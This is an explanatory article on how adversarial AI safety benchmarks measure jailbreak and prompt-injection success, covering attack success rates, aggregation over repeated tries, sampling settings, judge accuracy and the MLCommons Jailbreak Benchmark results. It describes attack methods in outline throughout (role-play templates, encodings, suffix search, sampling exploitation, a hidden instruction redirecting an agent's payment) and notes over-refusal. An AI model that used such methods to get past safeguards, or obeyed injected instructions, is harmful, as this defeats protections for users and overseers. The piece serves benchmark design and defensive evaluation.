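# How AI safety benchmarks are kept current as attacks and defences change

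## What an adversarial safety benchmark contains and why it goes out of date

An adversarial safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system misbehaves when someone is trying to make it misbehave. An ordinary safety test makes harmful requests in plain words and counts the unsafe answers. An adversarial test disguises those requests, because a system that refuses a plain request may comply with a disguised one. It may also plant instructions where the system will come across them. Developers use the scores to find weak safeguards, and companies and regulators use them as evidence when deciding whether a system is fit for use.

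A current example is the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes tests for AI. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's first complete run, on eight models whose weights anyone can download.

### One seed prompt from start to finish

A seed prompt is a harmful request stated plainly, such as a request for a phishing email, which tricks its reader into handing over a password. The MLCommons benchmark has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100, including a request for a phishing email.

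An attack then rewrites the seed prompt. The same attack can be applied to any seed. One casts the request as a role-play, for example, while others encode it or present it as a form to fill in. Some attacks rewrite the request once, while others repeatedly send a version to the model and revise it based on the reply. Which attacks belong in the test depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. In the MLCommons threat model, the attacker types a single message and cannot see the model's weights or hidden instructions, so version 1.0 excludes long conversations, images and tool-using agents.

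The rewritten prompt goes to the target system, which is either a bare model or a model together with its safeguards. A defence is any training, filter or system design meant to make attacks fail. Software called the harness runs every attack against every target system under fixed settings and records the results. Chao and colleagues warn that changing settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) or the method of sampling the model's words can sharply change the outcome.

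Next a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attack worked. Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True,

where *G* is the harmful goal and LLM(*P*) is the model's reply. On this definition a jailbreak is whatever the judge accepts as one, so an error in the judge goes straight into the score. A flat refusal and a working phishing email are easy to tell apart. A reply that agrees cheerfully and then offers nothing usable is harder. MLCommons scores each reply on two scales, "legitimization" and "enablement": roughly, whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. Several language models do the scoring, calibrated against human labels.

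The benchmark then converts the judge's verdicts into an attack success rate (ASR), which is *n*/*m* if the judge counts *n* successes among *m* goals. If an attack gets more than one try, the benchmark also needs an aggregation rule for turning several attempts into one result. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks using two rules, which are both defensible but measure different things. For 16 attacks, it took a single reply to each candidate prompt, so an attack that keeps revising its prompt could draw many replies to the same question. For the remaining attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, it generated 50 replies per question and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

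MLCommons also compares each system with itself. It sends the seed prompts unaltered, sends them again in rewritten form, and subtracts:

resilience gap = safe-reply rate without attack − safe-reply rate under attack.

Across all systems and attacks, unsafe replies rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Benchmarks then rank the target systems by grade or on a leaderboard. A high rank means little by itself, because a system can get one by refusing every request. JailbreakBench therefore pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to check whether systems also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

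### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The phishing example is a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, a user asks an AI agent to pay a bill, but the file with the bill contains a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere, and the agent obeys it. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace this weakness to language models taking in everything as text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

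Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different tests. A jailbreak request is harmful on its face, and the judge has to read the reply. A prompt injection may make a banking agent send money, which is an ordinary action for the agent and a failure only because the user never asked for it. A prompt injection test therefore needs both a user's task and an attacker's goal, and it has to check what the agent did. Researchers often use the term more loosely. Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, include "direct" prompt injection, where the user's own message overrides the system's standing instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Here the term covers only instructions hidden in content that an agent processes.

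### A short history

Adversarial testing of this kind began with image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model make mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, treats jailbreaks as the same unsolved problem in language models. In 2021 Croce and colleagues published RobustBench, which gave image classifiers a shared robustness test and a record of the best results.

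AdvBench (Zou et al., 2023), with about 500 harmful instructions, made it common to test language models on such instructions in bulk. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) added automated attacks with clearer threat models and scoring. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, added a public archive of successful prompts and fixed settings for running them. AgentDojo, released the same year, extended testing from chatbots to agents that use tools, in an environment where new attacks and defences can be added. The MLCommons programme reached its full run in stages. Version 0.5 introduced the resilience gap, and version 0.7 provided a scheme for classifying attacks but did not include a benchmark release.

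### Why the scores go stale

All benchmarks lose value with age. In their paper on *garak*, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue that security benchmarks lose it faster because attackers look for new ways in and defenders work to score well against known weaknesses, whether or not their fixes carry over to unknown ones.

An adversarial benchmark also differs from, say, a chemistry exam, whose questions stay equally hard, because it is supposed to show how well a system holds up against attackers, and attackers improve. If the judge scores the responses correctly, the success rate of a fixed list of attacks is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. That bound can stay the same for years while the attacker's true potential success rate rises.

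**New attacks are missing.** *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns attack papers into runnable code. Fang and colleagues note that engineers usually add attacks by hand, weeks or months after publication. Until they do, a benchmark omits every attack published after its cutoff. In the slides for their conference talk, Fang and colleagues count 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, more than 200 catalogued attacks, and nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

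These counts are rough. The 258 papers come from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which found 12 jailbreak benchmarks and took another 246 papers from four curated reading lists, up to November 2024. This counts papers on the subject, not attacks, and omits any that the lists' curators left out. The figure of 200 attacks comes from *JailbreakRadar*, where Chu and colleagues cite two online collections and call it infeasible to test everything in them. Even so, benchmarks run far fewer attacks than that. *JailbreakRadar* ran 17, Jailbreak Foundry 30 and MLCommons 12. A benchmark doesn't need all 200, since many are variants of one another. MLCommons aims to cover each category of attack rather than each variant, which works as long as new attacks fall into the existing categories.

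**Defences adapt to the attacks in the test.** Many benchmarks use a static attack set, meaning the same list of attacks is used on every target system. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this inadequate because it is "extremely easy" to build a defence that stops any specific attack but is weak against others. The resulting scores can be misleading. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues tested AIM, a role-play prompt that had circulated on a public website. It succeeded on 99% of questions against Vicuna, an early open model, and on none against Llama 3. Yet Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 39% of the same questions when the researchers asked them without any attack. Llama 3 most likely rejected the familiar prompt regardless of the question in it. Another attack, which searches at random for wording that works, succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3.

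In the MLCommons results, three of the eight systems similarly gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the rewritten prompt, errors in judging, and refusals triggered by prompts that look like jailbreaks. Of these, only real robustness would be a good sign. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the defence being tested. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past most existing guardrails.

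**Models change or disappear.** Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 name to a newer version of the model, and all but one of the attacks began to succeed less often. Scores from January no longer described the model offered under that name. GPT-4's results also drifted slightly, even though its version stayed the same throughout. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can test new attacks on it or update its score.

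**Judges have to score replies they were not built for.** Some of garak's detectors search the output for tell-tale phrases, and Derczynski and colleagues concede that such a detector catches one known problem and does not generalise to new ones. Chu and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge often counted a reply as a successful attack when it only reworded the forbidden question. A new attack can also expose a fault in the judge that nobody had noticed. MLCommons ran twelve attacks and had to drop one from its results because the evaluator could not handle it.

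**Public prompts end up in training data, sometimes deliberately.** *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes safety training on data built from HarmBench's harmful instructions, with HarmBench also used to help select the final models. A HarmBench score for those models would now be weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar requests, and the paper rightly reports its jailbreak results on other test sets. Chao and colleagues recommend the JailbreakBench archive as a starting point for training models to resist jailbreaks.

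It is harder to establish how much such exposure inflates scores. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails, which are models that screen requests for harmful content. The most accurate one correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of prompts written for the study. Young suspects contamination, but the new prompts were also different in kind, with many disguised as business or research requests, and may simply have been harder. There were only 145 of them. Another guardrail's accuracy fell by just 6.5 percentage points, so a large drop isn't inevitable. The standard precaution is a held-out set, which is test material kept from developers so they can't tune a system to it.

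Benchmark software also goes out of date. Chu and colleagues studied 31 safety benchmarks, including some on prompt injection and hallucination, and found public code for 27. They report that only 39% of the benchmark repositories worked without modification. One common fault was that the code relied on an outside library without specifying a version, so an update to the library broke the benchmark. Users then make their own repairs, so two groups may be running different tests while believing they are the same.

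### Freezing or updating

If a maintainer leaves the benchmark unchanged, scores from different years remain comparable, but they measure resistance to attacks that defenders dealt with long ago. Adding attacks and replacing judges keeps the scores relevant but makes them no longer comparable with the old ones. Fang and colleagues express this difficulty as a formula in which attack success rate (ASR) is a function of the dataset, the model, the judge and the protocol. One paper reports 82.2% for its attack and another reports 88.0%, but the datasets and target models differ, so those figures don't show which attack is stronger.

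Their own results show how much a benchmark score depends on the choice of attacks. With the dataset, judge and harness fixed, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, with a mean of 29.5%. AIM and TAP, both from 2023, never succeeded, and neither did DeepInception. GPT-5.1 would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of those three attacks, while the three strongest results that the slides single out, at 94%, 90% and 78%, average 87%.

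Existing benchmarks handle this in different ways. AgentDojo argued from the start that a static benchmark "would be of limited use". JailbreakBench keeps its evaluation method fixed but accepts new attacks, and it archives the prompts so that later work has a stable basis for comparison. MLCommons issues numbered releases, and for version 1.1 it plans more consistent human labelling, a broader choice of target systems and wider attack coverage. The new labels and the added attacks could each change a system's score even if the system itself had not changed. To separate a change in the model from a change in the test, a maintainer needs to run some of the same target systems, called anchor systems, on both the old version and the new.

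## Defining the metric so that success rates can be compared

Running anchor systems on two versions of a benchmark helps only if the score means the same thing in both, and a bare percentage doesn't reveal what it means. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates a party's support among all voters. Three choices determine which probability it is. The success criterion *s* defines which replies count as misbehaviour. The distribution of goals *D* covers the harmful requests that the claim is about. The conditions *C* set out what the attacker knows, can access and can spend. The quantity of interest is then

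attack success probability = Pr[*s*(reply, *P*) = 1],

where *P* is a seed prompt drawn from *D* and the attack runs under *C*. Nobody can observe this probability directly. A benchmark substitutes a finite list of seed prompts for *D* and a judge for *s*, and reports the ASR as its estimate.

On this view, a comparison of two attack success rates must meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would not fix that mismatch. The second is measurement validity, which means that the seed prompts and the judge capture the goals and the success criterion that the claim is about.

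A success rate can be invalid before anyone runs an attack if the seed prompts don't ask for what they are meant to. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks using prompts that were meant to be requests that providers' usage policies forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues read those prompts and found that some ask for tips on using adult dating apps, or how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, often because the prompt asks whether the model *can* do something and doesn't give it enough detail to do it. Without any attack, the comparison counted between 31% and 52% of the answers as harmful, depending on the model, and some of those answers were probably harmless. The judge that labels answers as harmful can also distort a comparison.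 If it makes more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's, it can create a difference where none exists.

### One try against 392

Failures of coherence are easier to miss because both numbers have the same name. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. GCG searches for a string of text to add to the prompt, while Generation Exploitation keeps the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples words. The paper reported success rates of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that the latter was more effective.

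Huang and colleagues gave the two attacks different numbers of tries. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search on each goal and then generated one reply. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model selected the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. GCG's 0.31 is therefore the success rate for a single reply, while Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is close to the share of goals on which at least one of 392 replies succeeds.

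A little arithmetic shows how much that matters. Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an attack works once in a hundred independent tries (*p* = 0.01), the chance that at least one of *k* = 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so the attack looks nearly perfect under this rule. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from the published figures. GCG produces a new candidate at each of its 500 steps, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that counts GCG as successful if any of 392 of those candidates works.

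Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often an attacker would succeed without using any attack. They sent each of the 160 prompts published by Chu and colleagues, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of the 17 attacks had a published success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the 83% and 88% figures are not strictly comparable because they used a different judge, though they expect the two judges to mostly agree. They also ran the model at a temperature of 2.0, which is far above ordinary use. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

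A measured success rate can depend heavily on how many replies are sampled per request and on who or what judges them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted a single success. With 100 replies per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% for a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% for a trained classifier and 50% for a language model that followed written scoring criteria. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. The judges differ partly because false alarms accumulate over many tries, as real successes do. But even the lowest figure is far above the zero found with one reply per request.

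Maintainers should run the unaltered seed prompts with the same settings and number of tries as each attack. If an attack gets 50 tries and the plain prompt gets one, the attack's success rate will include any successes that repetition alone would have produced.

### Choosing the aggregation rule

The rule for combining several attempts into one result can determine which of two systems looks safer. In a hypothetical comparison, each attempt against system A succeeds with probability 0.02 on every goal, while each attempt against system B succeeds with probability 0.5 on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest.

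| A goal counts as achieved if | Expected rate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first try works | mean of *p* | 2% | 5% |
| any of 5 tries works | mean of 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| any of 6 tries works | mean of 1 − (1 − *p*)^6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| any of 100 tries works | mean of 1 − (1 − *p*)^100 | 87% | 10% |
| both of 2 tries work | mean of *p*² | 0.04% | 2.5% |

The two systems are the same in every row, and only the definition of success changes. When the attacker gets one try at each goal, the success rate against System B is more than twice the rate against System A. With six or more tries, the rate is higher against System A. With a hundred, the attacker achieves almost every goal against System A but only about one in ten against System B. If both of two tries must work, the rate is again higher against System B.

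The "mean" in the second column is the average of the results from applying the formula to each goal separately. Nguyen and colleagues warn against applying the formula once to the average *p*. For System B, whose average *p* is 0.05, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%, when the true figure is 10%. The shortcut is exact only if every goal is equally hard. Otherwise it overstates the success rate for repeated tries, because it treats a weakness on a few goals as a weakness on all of them.

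Such reversals also occur in real comparisons between attacks. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave several attacks the same number of calls to the target system. With five calls to Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second model to refine its prompts succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% for one that keeps sending randomly altered copies. With 100 calls, the random attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that random alteration started behind a trained attack model on GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. By the thousandth, it led by 92.6% to 75.2%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger swing when they changed the number of tries allowed for two attacks on Vicuna. One rose from 32% to 66% and the other fell from 64% to 16%.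 However, they also cut the second attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of tries doesn't account for the whole swing.

The right rule depends on the threat model. Feng et al. argue that attackers can automate thousands of attempts, so the success rate after many tries measures risk more faithfully. He et al. point out that commercial providers limit the rate of queries and may suspend an account that keeps sending adversarial ones, which makes unlimited tries unrealistic. A rule with many tries is appropriate for open-weight models, because nobody can cut off an attacker who has downloaded the model. For a hosted system, the relevant *k* is the number of attempts an attacker gets before the provider notices, and usually only the provider knows that number.

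The any-of-*k* rule also assumes that the attacker can pick out the one good reply among the failures, as the judge does in a benchmark. This is easy with a phishing email, but the novices whom the safeguards are meant to stop may find it hard with technical instructions.

When an attack comes in several variants, such as different templates or settings, a benchmark can report the success rate of the best single variant over all goals, or it can count a goal as achieved if any variant works on it. The second figure can never be lower than the first. Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors have used the label "Top-1" for both. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal report that, for two families of attacks, the best variant failed on some prompts that other variants succeeded on. A developer who patches against the best variant alone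 would leave those prompts exposed. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting how success is distributed over the variants alongside the headline figure.

Maintainers who choose the best variant of an attack should do so on prompts and systems that they leave out of the test. Otherwise they will choose some variants that only did well by luck, and the success rate will be too high. MLCommons mostly followed this practice. It chose each attack's settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept those prompts out of the benchmark. However, one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct Turbo, was also among the systems tested, and another version of the same model had helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues disclose the overlap and note that it may make this system look less resilient than it is.

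### Estimating the rate for many tries

Running 1,000 tries on every goal takes a lot of computation, but the result can be estimated from fewer tries. Making 100 tries per goal, taking the observed share of successes as that goal's *p*, and applying the formula gives an estimate that is too low. If one try in 500 works on a goal, 100 tries will show no success about 82% of the time, and this method then sets *p* to zero. Yet the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries on that goal is 86%.

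Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its shape to all the goals together. For large numbers of tries this leads to a simple rule. If ASR@*n* is the share of goals achieved within *n* tries, then

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*,

where *a* is one of the two shape parameters. It is small when many goals have a *p* close to zero, and the rate then climbs slowly. For example, with 60% of goals achieved after 100 tries and *a* = 0.3, the rule predicts about 80% after 1,000.

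A test of the method covered 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, with 100 tries on each of 159 prompts. The average error in predicting the success rate at 1,000 tries was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious method. The fitted shape applies only to one set of prompts, one attack, one target and one judge, so a maintainer must refit it whenever any of these changes. The method also assumes that tries are independent, which isn't true of an attack that adapts after each refusal.

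If the harness saves the result of every try, a maintainer can use one run to plot success against number of tries, instead of choosing a single *k*. Readers can then pick the point on the curve that matches their own threat model. He and colleagues publish such curves, counting every reply from the target system as one call. They chose this unit because every attack of this kind has to query the target, and anyone running the test can count the queries. The count leaves out the work of any helper models, so two attacks that make the same number of calls may use different amounts of compute.

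### The Resilience Gap

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, addresses the baseline problem by running each seed prompt in plain and attacked form with the same generation settings. It counts every reply separately, so its attack success rate (ASR) is a share of replies, and repeating an attack does not in itself raise the rate.

MLCommons chose its seed prompts from about 12,000 public practice prompts belonging to AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. It ran them on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. Within each of the eleven hazards, which range from violent crime to privacy, it then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most systems had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 that were short, direct and easy to transform. Favouring prompts that most systems answered safely suits a test of attacks, because an attack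 can't show an effect if every system already complies with the plain request. But because the prompts were selected this way, the baseline figure doesn't estimate how often these systems comply with harmful requests in general.

MLCommons also chose the systems by a rule. It ranked open-weight chat models by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. Ten qualified, but two dropped out when the hosting service changed its offering.

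Since every reply is either safe or unsafe, the drop in the safe-reply rate that MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap can also be written as

Resilience Gap = ASR − baseline unsafe-reply rate.

The overall gap of 7.57 points is smaller than the 19.8-point gap in version 0.5, but that version used different systems, seeds, attacks and judges.

Subtracting the baseline reveals a difference between two hazards whose safeguards look about equally weak by ASR alone. Under attack, the systems gave unsafe replies to 16.67% of prompts about violent crime and 17.67% of prompts about sexual content. On the plain prompts, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%, so the gaps are 15.11 and −2.64 percentage points. Attacks defeated a safeguard against violent crime that had been working, whereas there was less of a safeguard against sexual content to defeat. However, the violent crime baseline rests on only three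 unsafe replies out of 192 (24 seeds on eight systems).

Let *x* be the share of pairs in which the plain prompt drew a safe reply and the attacked version an unsafe one, and *y* the share in which the reverse happened. All other pairs cancel out in the subtraction, so the gap is *x* − *y*. It is negative when attacks turn more unsafe replies into safe ones than the reverse, as they did for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The gap can be zero even when attacks have an effect, for example if they make safe replies unsafe in a tenth of the pairs and unsafe replies safe in another tenth. Publishing *x* and *y* separately would remove this ambiguity, and a benchmark with paired runs already has the data.

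The gap also differed by model size. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models. Given the average over all systems, this implies that the gap averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference preliminary because they tested so few systems.

The average over attacks understates what a well-informed attacker can do even with this fixed list, because an attacker would use what works best. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other categories stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%. The average also falls whenever a maintainer adds a weak attack, even though no system has become safer. The gap therefore shows how much damage a given set of attacks does beyond the baseline, but it should appear next to the ASR and the baseline rate.

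### Settings that change the rate

Even when the goals, judge and aggregation rule are fixed, how the harness runs the target system can change the score by more than the differences people want to measure.

Response length was an early example of a setting that affects the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing the number of tokens (word fragments) the target system could generate could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases. Earlier papers had used different limits, so their results were not comparable. HarmBench set the limit at 512 tokens and introduced a judge that was less sensitive to it. Chouldechova and colleagues see the effect as a fault in the judge. More text at the end of a harmful reply shouldn't make it harmless, but it gives a phrase-matching judge more chances to find something that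 looks like a refusal. A maintainer still has to set one limit for all tests, because any later judge may have a similar weakness.

The success rate also depends on the system prompt and the technical set-up. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen. They varied the chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the system's), the filter on which tokens the attack may use, and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system message, it dropped to 47%. Most papers don't mention all of these details, so a reader who saw 47% in one paper and 85% in another would probably conclude that the model or the attack had changed.

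The effect of sampling temperature can depend on the number of tries. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed and lifted others slightly above zero, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average. They don't cancel out over repeated tries, because a prompt that goes from 0 to 0.03 gains a 78% chance of at least one success in 49 tries, while one that drops from 0.9 to 0.6 is still almost certain to succeed at least once. Temperature and number of tries therefore have to be reported together. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate also rose with temperature.

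HarmBench avoided this variation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same reply each time. This makes the test repeatable and takes little compute. But many people run models with some randomness, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that a deterministic test should be used only as a control, because it can miss failures that appear when a request is repeated.

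Success rates vary partly by chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use 100 prompts or fewer. This confidence interval covers only the random sampling of prompts. The attack, the replies and the judge add further randomness, and *The Great Pretender* (2026), by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, cites earlier work showing that evaluators need several complete runs to estimate it. Generating 100 replies within one run does not replace those runs, because the replies all share the same attack prompts and set-up.

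### What to publish with a rate

Nguyen and colleagues set out the records that another researcher would need in order to check a rate and repeat the test. Their list, extended to cover the problems above, gives the following minimum for any published ASR:

- the success criterion in words, any score threshold, and the judge's exact version and instructions
- the seed prompts or a stable identifier for them, how they were chosen, how many there are, and how categories of different sizes are weighted
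- the exact version of the target system, including its system prompt, chat template, numerical precision and any filters around the model
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the random seeds and the maximum length of a reply
- the version and settings of each attack, what access it assumes, which other models it uses, and on which prompts and systems its settings were selected
- the maximum number of replies per goal, the number of parallel searches and the rule for stopping early
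- the aggregation rule, including whether the percentage counts replies or goals and how results from different attacks are combined
- the result for unaltered seed prompts, once with a single try and once with as many tries as the attack had
- a confidence interval and the number of complete runs behind it
- any attacks, prompts or replies left out of the calculation, with the reason

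## Judging whether an attack succeeded, and replacing the judge

Researchers use at least three rules for deciding whether an attack has succeeded. The loosest counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. A stricter rule requires a real attempt at what the seed prompt asks for, and the strictest requires content that would help someone cause the intended harm. If the seed prompt asks for a phishing email, a general account of how phishing works meets the loosest rule, but only a usable email meets the strictest. Maple and colleagues cite these differences as one reason they could not always reproduce the success rates in attack papers.

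The rule for counting an attack as successful can change the success rate threefold, even if the replies and the judge stay the same. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 replies, produced by the open model Qwen 2.5 7B under nine kinds of attack, into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Based on the labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference judge, the success rate is 52.0% if every reply other than a refusal counts as a success, but 16.9% if only compliance counts.

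Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, propose an even stricter rule that also requires the content to be correct, complete enough to follow and in a workable order. Their judge, SEAV, splits a reply into steps and checks each one against web searches. They applied it to samples of replies that four public benchmarks had labelled successful. On three of the four, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled replies.

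The right rule depends on the claim. For a developer testing whether a safeguard holds, an incorrect answer to a forbidden request is still a failure, as Wu and colleagues accept. A claim about how much an attack helps a criminal needs the stricter rule and a judge that can tell whether the instructions would work.

### From phrase matching to graded rubrics

The first judges searched a reply for refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. This takes little computation and is repeatable, but a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Chao and colleagues compared six judges for JailbreakBench on 300 exchanges, 200 of them jailbreak attempts that three experts had labelled. Phrase matching wrongly counted 64.2% of the harmless replies as successes.

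Other early studies used content-moderation classifiers, which can flag a toxic reply that doesn't fulfil the request and miss a harmful answer that is politely worded. HarmBench therefore trained a classifier that takes as input both the description of the harmful behaviour and the reply. JailbreakBench instead uses written instructions to prompt a general-purpose language model for a single overall verdict.

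Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT (2024) to deal with "empty jailbreaks", replies that seem to comply but offer nothing useful. It scores refusals as zero and rates any other reply on how specific and how convincing it is, then combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. JADES (2025) splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply's answer to each.

The MLCommons judge first checks for a refusal and decodes any reply written in code or cipher. It then scores the reply from 0 to 2 on legitimization and on enablement. Legitimization is 0 if the reply condemns the harmful act, 1 if it is neutral, and 2 if it endorses the act or complies as though the request were routine. Enablement is 0 for no help, 1 for background or common knowledge, and 2 for specific information that someone could act on. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either scale makes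 the reply a violation, but for privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

Under this rule, a reply is a violation if it approves of a crime but offers nothing usable, or if it condemns the crime but explains how to commit it. A single safe-or-unsafe verdict would not distinguish the two. Because the scores are separate from the rule, MLCommons can also change the threshold later without relabelling the replies.

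### How judges perform on attacked replies

Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying language model for the five judges that need one. JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT followed with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 78%, because only 73 of the 330 replies in that set were successes. More than a third of the replies that JailbreakBench's judge flagged there were not successes.

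*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. It tested four open models with plain requests and four attacks. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 replies that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper's text attaches its two percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts fit the rest of its data.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

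These figures describe judges' accuracy only on replies that one judge had already flagged, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that judges handle easily. Nobody labelled the replies that the first judge didn't flag, so the study can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed. The figures are still relevant to benchmarks that count a goal as achieved as soon as one reply among thousands is flagged, because their scores depend on flagged replies.

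Wu and colleagues tested whether judges detect wrong answers. They collected 154 replies from models that had chosen to give a false answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, JADES 79.2% and SEAV 42.2%. Nobody checked each reply, so some may have been accurate. In a second test, they put the steps of ordinary how-to articles into an order that shouldn't work. StrongREJECT then rejected 1.5% of the articles it had accepted in their original order, and SEAV rejected 61.0% of those it had accepted.

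JADES came first in Mu's comparison but did badly in this one. The two results are compatible because Mu counted partially successful replies as successes, while Wu and colleagues required correct ones. A judge's accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which criterion the human labellers applied.

Judges can also miss successes. Bin Safi's eight judges labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the same 900 replies as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B judged a second set of 900 replies, written by Gemma 3 12B, and labelled none as compliant. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the labels, because most of the replies were refusals. The small judge models had mostly labelled compliant answers as evasions, especially when the attack had asked for a story or an account of the past. The instructions listed fiction and educational overviews among the signs of evasion, and the small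 models seem to have judged the replies by their style. Bin Safi did not treat any set of labels as the truth, but human volunteers found compliance in 27.1% of a sample where the reference judge found 16.5%.

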